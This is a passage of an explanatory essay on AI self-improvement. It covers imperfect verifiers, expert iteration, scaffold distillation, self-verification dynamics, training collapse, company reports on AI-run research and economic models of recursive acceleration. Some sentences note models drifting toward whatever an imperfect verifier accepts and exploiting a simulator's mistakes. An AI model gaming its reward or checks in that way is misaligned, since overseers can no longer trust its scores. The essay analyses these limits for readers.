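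The analogy is hardest to apply to open-ended judgement, such as choosing a research question or weighing conflicting evidence, because, as Zenil and colleagues note, the evaluator may itself have to improve. If one family of models proposes the answers, sets the targets and judges the results, a rising score may only mean that the models agree with each other more.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on training AI agents with dependable checks, estimates the cost of an imperfect verifier. Let ε measure how far the verifier's idea of a correct answer is from the truth, and let C be the largest possible reward. After long training, the model's true reward is at least

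reward expected by the verifier − C × √(2ε)

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.005, the true reward could be 0.1 lower than the verifier's estimate. If ε is 0.02, it could be 0.2 lower. More rounds of training don't reduce ε, because the model moves towards whatever the verifier accepts. The paper describes this as relocating collapse instead of eliminating it.

### Gains that happen only once

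A chain of models can average out the original teachers' random errors only once. If a chess model always plays its most common move in each position, a successor trained on its games has no variation left to average out.

Successive students also eventually stop correcting a systematic error. If a second student learned the Poisson equation from the first one's output, it would find the same solution, with the same error from the cell size.

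Suppose half of a teacher model's mistakes are random, 30 per cent come from a design flaw that another model could avoid, and 20 per cent come from facts it never learned. A student model could at best remove the first two kinds, and ten more generations of the same training would still leave the last 20 per cent. To keep improving, a chain of models needs new information or new computation in each round.

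### Search that teaches the network

AlphaZero's self-play shows how computation can drive repeated improvement. It is an example of expert iteration, a name that Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber gave to this kind of method in 2017. Each round works roughly like this:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search program uses these suggestions to explore many lines of play, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
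3. Training adjusts the network to match the moves chosen by the search and the results of the finished games.
4. The next search uses the improved network, so it gets more out of the same amount of computation.

A simple game shows why this can continue past the first round. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. At the start, the network can't predict which player will win, and the search looks only one move ahead.

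| Round | Counters left | Result for the player to move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | Win |
| 2 | 3 | Loss |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | Win |
| 4 | 6 | Loss |

In the first round, the search finds that a player facing one or two counters can win immediately, and the network learns this. In the second round, the search finds that every move from three counters leaves the opponent with one or two. The network has already learned that the opponent wins from there, so three counters is a losing position.

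After 20 rounds, the network correctly predicts the winner for every pile of up to 30 counters. A program that checked every line of play from 30 counters without storing results would go through about 1.3 million lines. A network that only copied its own earlier predictions would never learn which player wins.

The rules ground this loop, and the search works out what follows from them. Progress ends once the network has learned the whole game. The method also needs a way to try out moves exactly and with little computation. Proof assistants can provide that in mathematics, and running the code can in programming, but nobody can play out a thousand versions of a research career to see which topic was best. A program could search through simulated consequences instead, but it would also exploit the simulator's mistakes.

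### How much of the search a student can absorb

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tested whether a language model can learn to do without the search that helps it. The teachers were models inside a scaffold, which is a program that calls a model many times, tracks the results and selects the next prompt. In one scaffold, the model could undo a step if a verifier found that it had made success less likely. The students learned from written records of these searches.

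In the smaller tests, the models had about 680,000 weights. They had to close nested brackets correctly or solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. Students of the same size as the model inside the scaffold never matched the scaffolded teacher:

- Students that started from the existing model stayed close to its accuracy, well below the teacher's.
- Students trained from scratch did worse than the existing model without its scaffold.
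- More data, longer training and different ways of writing down the search didn't close the gap.

The team found a similar gap in competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. The scaffolded model reached 43.6 per cent accuracy with 85 calls per problem, while a student of the same size levelled off at about 36 per cent in a single pass. Allowing training to adjust more weights raised the student's accuracy by only 2.2 points, but a student with 4 billion weights closed the gap.

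Gai and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of steps a model can carry out in sequence. Suppose the task is to determine whether any route connects two towns on a map. A scaffold can do this by repeatedly querying the model about whether a road joins two neighbouring towns. A transformer of fixed depth has to reach the answer in a limited number of steps. Assuming a widely believed but unproven conjecture about computation, Gai and colleagues prove that such a model can't solve every map, even with a short chain of reasoning.

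Models can overcome this limit by writing out longer reasoning. In an arithmetic test, student models trained to write out more steps first matched and then outperformed a model that combined shorter reasoning with a verifier-guided search.

Expert iteration could still work despite these results, because the student doesn't have to match the search. It only has to improve on the old network and give the next search a better starting point. AlphaZero's network also plays worse without its search. It was trained to predict the move its search chose, whereas the students in these tests had to write out the search itself, which is probably harder. Still, the fine-tuned students in the smaller tests barely improved on the model they started from. A successor may therefore need to be larger or reason for longer, and either would take more compute to run.

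### When the model checks its own answers

A language model can also act as its own verifier. This can work if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how far such training can go.

They compare two measures. Solver uncertainty is low when the model gives a high probability to its own single answers. Verifier uncertainty is the same measure for the best of several answers, which the model selects partly by scoring them itself. Training on the selected answers reduces both:

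rate of change of solver uncertainty = −α × E

rate of change of verifier uncertainty = −β × E

Here E grows with the gap between the two measures, and α is larger than β because the solver improves faster. The gap therefore shrinks, progress slows, and both measures approach a limit exponentially.

Suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.8, where lower is better, and training continues until the gap closes. If the verifier never improves, the solver stops at 0.8. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, they meet at 0.6. A larger starting gap allows more total improvement, but the gap shrinks during training.

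Sun and colleagues assumed the equations and fitted them to experiments, rather than deriving them from how networks learn. In tests on mathematics problems with a small model, Phi-4-mini, the gap shrank at a rate roughly proportional to its own size, as the theory assumes. A greater weakness is that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can become more confident in a wrong answer.

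Sun and colleagues also added a limited amount of help from an outside verifier. It made little difference to the final result whether this help came early or late in training. That finding concerns only timing, so it can still matter which mistakes the verifier corrects, as in the example of the rare storm.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a similar loop improved at first and then got worse. They ran a method called R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights. One copy of the model writes questions, and another answers each question several times. The method treats the most common answer as correct, without an outside check.

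Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked in round 4 of 15 and began to decline in round 9. To see why, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on each round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. This measure of new content fell to zero in round 3, one round before the peak. They suggest stopping when it stays low for two rounds. The measure detects new content whether or not it is true, since a page of random words would also be hard to predict.

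### A working grader is not enough

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) found that training can fail even when a program checks every answer. Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The models wrote programs, a grader marked each one right or wrong, and training made the successful ones more likely.

In one 200-step training run, the share of problems that the model with 7 billion weights solved on the first attempt rose from 25 per cent to 81 per cent within 50 steps. By step 200 it solved almost none. The problems and the grader stayed the same. Lin thinks the model first became better at using skills it already had, then narrowed its answers to brittle patterns and lost much of its general programming ability.

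Those figures come from a single run, so Lin's shorter training runs, which he repeated with different random seeds, are stronger evidence. Each of these runs had ten stages of 20 steps. The table gives the average share of problems solved on the first attempt after the last stage.

| Training method | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE, with a record of which earlier changes helped | 9.5% | 13.8% |
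| REINFORCE, stopped soon after the expected peak | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | – | 20.7% |

GRPO, a newer method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question, raised the final score. But the 7-billion-weight model still lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of a typical stage, as it did with REINFORCE. Each method had only three to five runs, so the difference between early stopping and GRPO could easily be due to chance.

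This collapse differs from the loss of rare events in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment because the training method damaged the model even though the grader kept supplying outside correction. Developers can limit the damage by saving the best version and returning to it, much as a weather service can reject an upgrade that makes forecasts worse, but this doesn't improve the model any further. Gains on the training problems also did not carry over to separate sets of harder and non-English problems with any method Lin used.

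### Imitation and research

People use "self-improvement" for two different processes, and the evidence above mainly concerns training on a model's own output. Zenil and colleagues argue that this kind of training has no built-in direction of improvement. If Q is the predecessor's distribution of outputs and R is the successor's, the expected training loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the predecessor's output, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor differs from its predecessor and is zero only when the two are identical. Perfect training therefore produces a copy. Any difference comes from something else in the process, such as limited data, the successor's design or a test that selects some outputs over others.

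In the more ambitious sense, an AI system improves the methods that produce AI systems. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use an earlier classification of recursive self-improvement into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, a system gets better within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. In the strong form, it also gets better at improving itself. They say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form, and that current self-improvement loops tend to level off and depend on outside benchmarks.

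AI research doesn't have to be a closed data loop, even if AI systems do all of it. Suppose an AI agent proposes a new training method. It trains one small model with the old method and another with the new one, then compares them on problems with known answers. The comparison can show that the agent was wrong about the new method. If the new method does better, the next large model may use it to learn from human text.

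The closest weather equivalent to an AI system that builds its successor is therefore a weather service that improves its own simulator, not an emulator trained on another emulator's output. When ECMWF revised its convection formulas, observations could confirm that the forecasts improved. The same test would have worked if an AI system had proposed the formulas. Zenil and colleagues make a similar distinction between a system that works without people and one that works without outside correction.

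An experiment still tests only what the researchers measure. If AI agents chose new training methods by their scores on a flawed benchmark, the successors could get worse at things the benchmark leaves out, even if every experiment were real.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives several examples of AI systems doing this kind of work. In one, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the figures depend on how inefficient the starting code was and don't represent speed-ups in real training.

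In another test, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the problem Burns and colleagues had studied. A score of 0 per cent meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring system, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

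Like forecasting, both tasks have a clear numerical score. Anthropic's evidence on judgement is weaker. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the answers. It could see how each session had ended, which gave it some outside information, but it may have favoured suggestions similar to those it would have made.

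OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. OpenAI says it has an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a very small share of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities.

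Both companies measured their own systems and have a commercial interest in the results. Measures such as hours of agent time or lines of code also show activity more than progress. The strongest argument for taking the results seriously is Anthropic's claim that most AI research is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If so, systems that can run and interpret experiments could greatly speed up progress even if people still had to choose the direction.

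### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this help would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as growth in AI capabilities that speeds up even if the number of researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Fully automated research wouldn't guarantee this, because new ideas may become harder to find.

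In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find still better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

- The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. The team estimates it at about 1.
- The effect of AI on research is the increase in effective research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their rough estimate is 9 per cent, or 0.09.
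- The effect of algorithms on AI is how much the index rises as algorithms become more efficient. They use a value of 6.5, which means that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

Self-sustaining acceleration requires a product above 1, but these estimates give

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

Feedback of this strength would still more than double the gain from extra research. If the company increased its research effort by 1 per cent, algorithmic efficiency would rise by 1 per cent directly, then by another 0.6 per cent through better AI, then by 0.35 per cent and so on, eventually reaching a total of about 2.4 per cent. But each addition is smaller than the last, so progress would slow if researchers and computing power stopped growing.

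Reaching the threshold would require each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent instead of 9. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the estimate is very rough. It relies partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which Anthropic acknowledges can be too high. But the effect has grown recently, and Cunningham's team doesn't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

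The computing needed for experiments could also limit the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. If ideas become easy to produce but testing them still takes a lot of computing, more capable AI will help less. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for delay, since an improvement can't speed up research until it has passed through the whole development process and researchers have begun to use it.

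Acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours, and AI makes one of them 50 times faster. The total falls from 100 hours to 51, so training is only about twice as fast. Speeding up the same process further saves at most one more hour. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. It ends unless AI also speeds up the slower process.

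They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models. Progress in programming and mathematics could therefore accelerate while broader abilities improve more slowly. Progress could eventually spread from the checkable tasks to the others, but the condition for acceleration in AI research doesn't require that.
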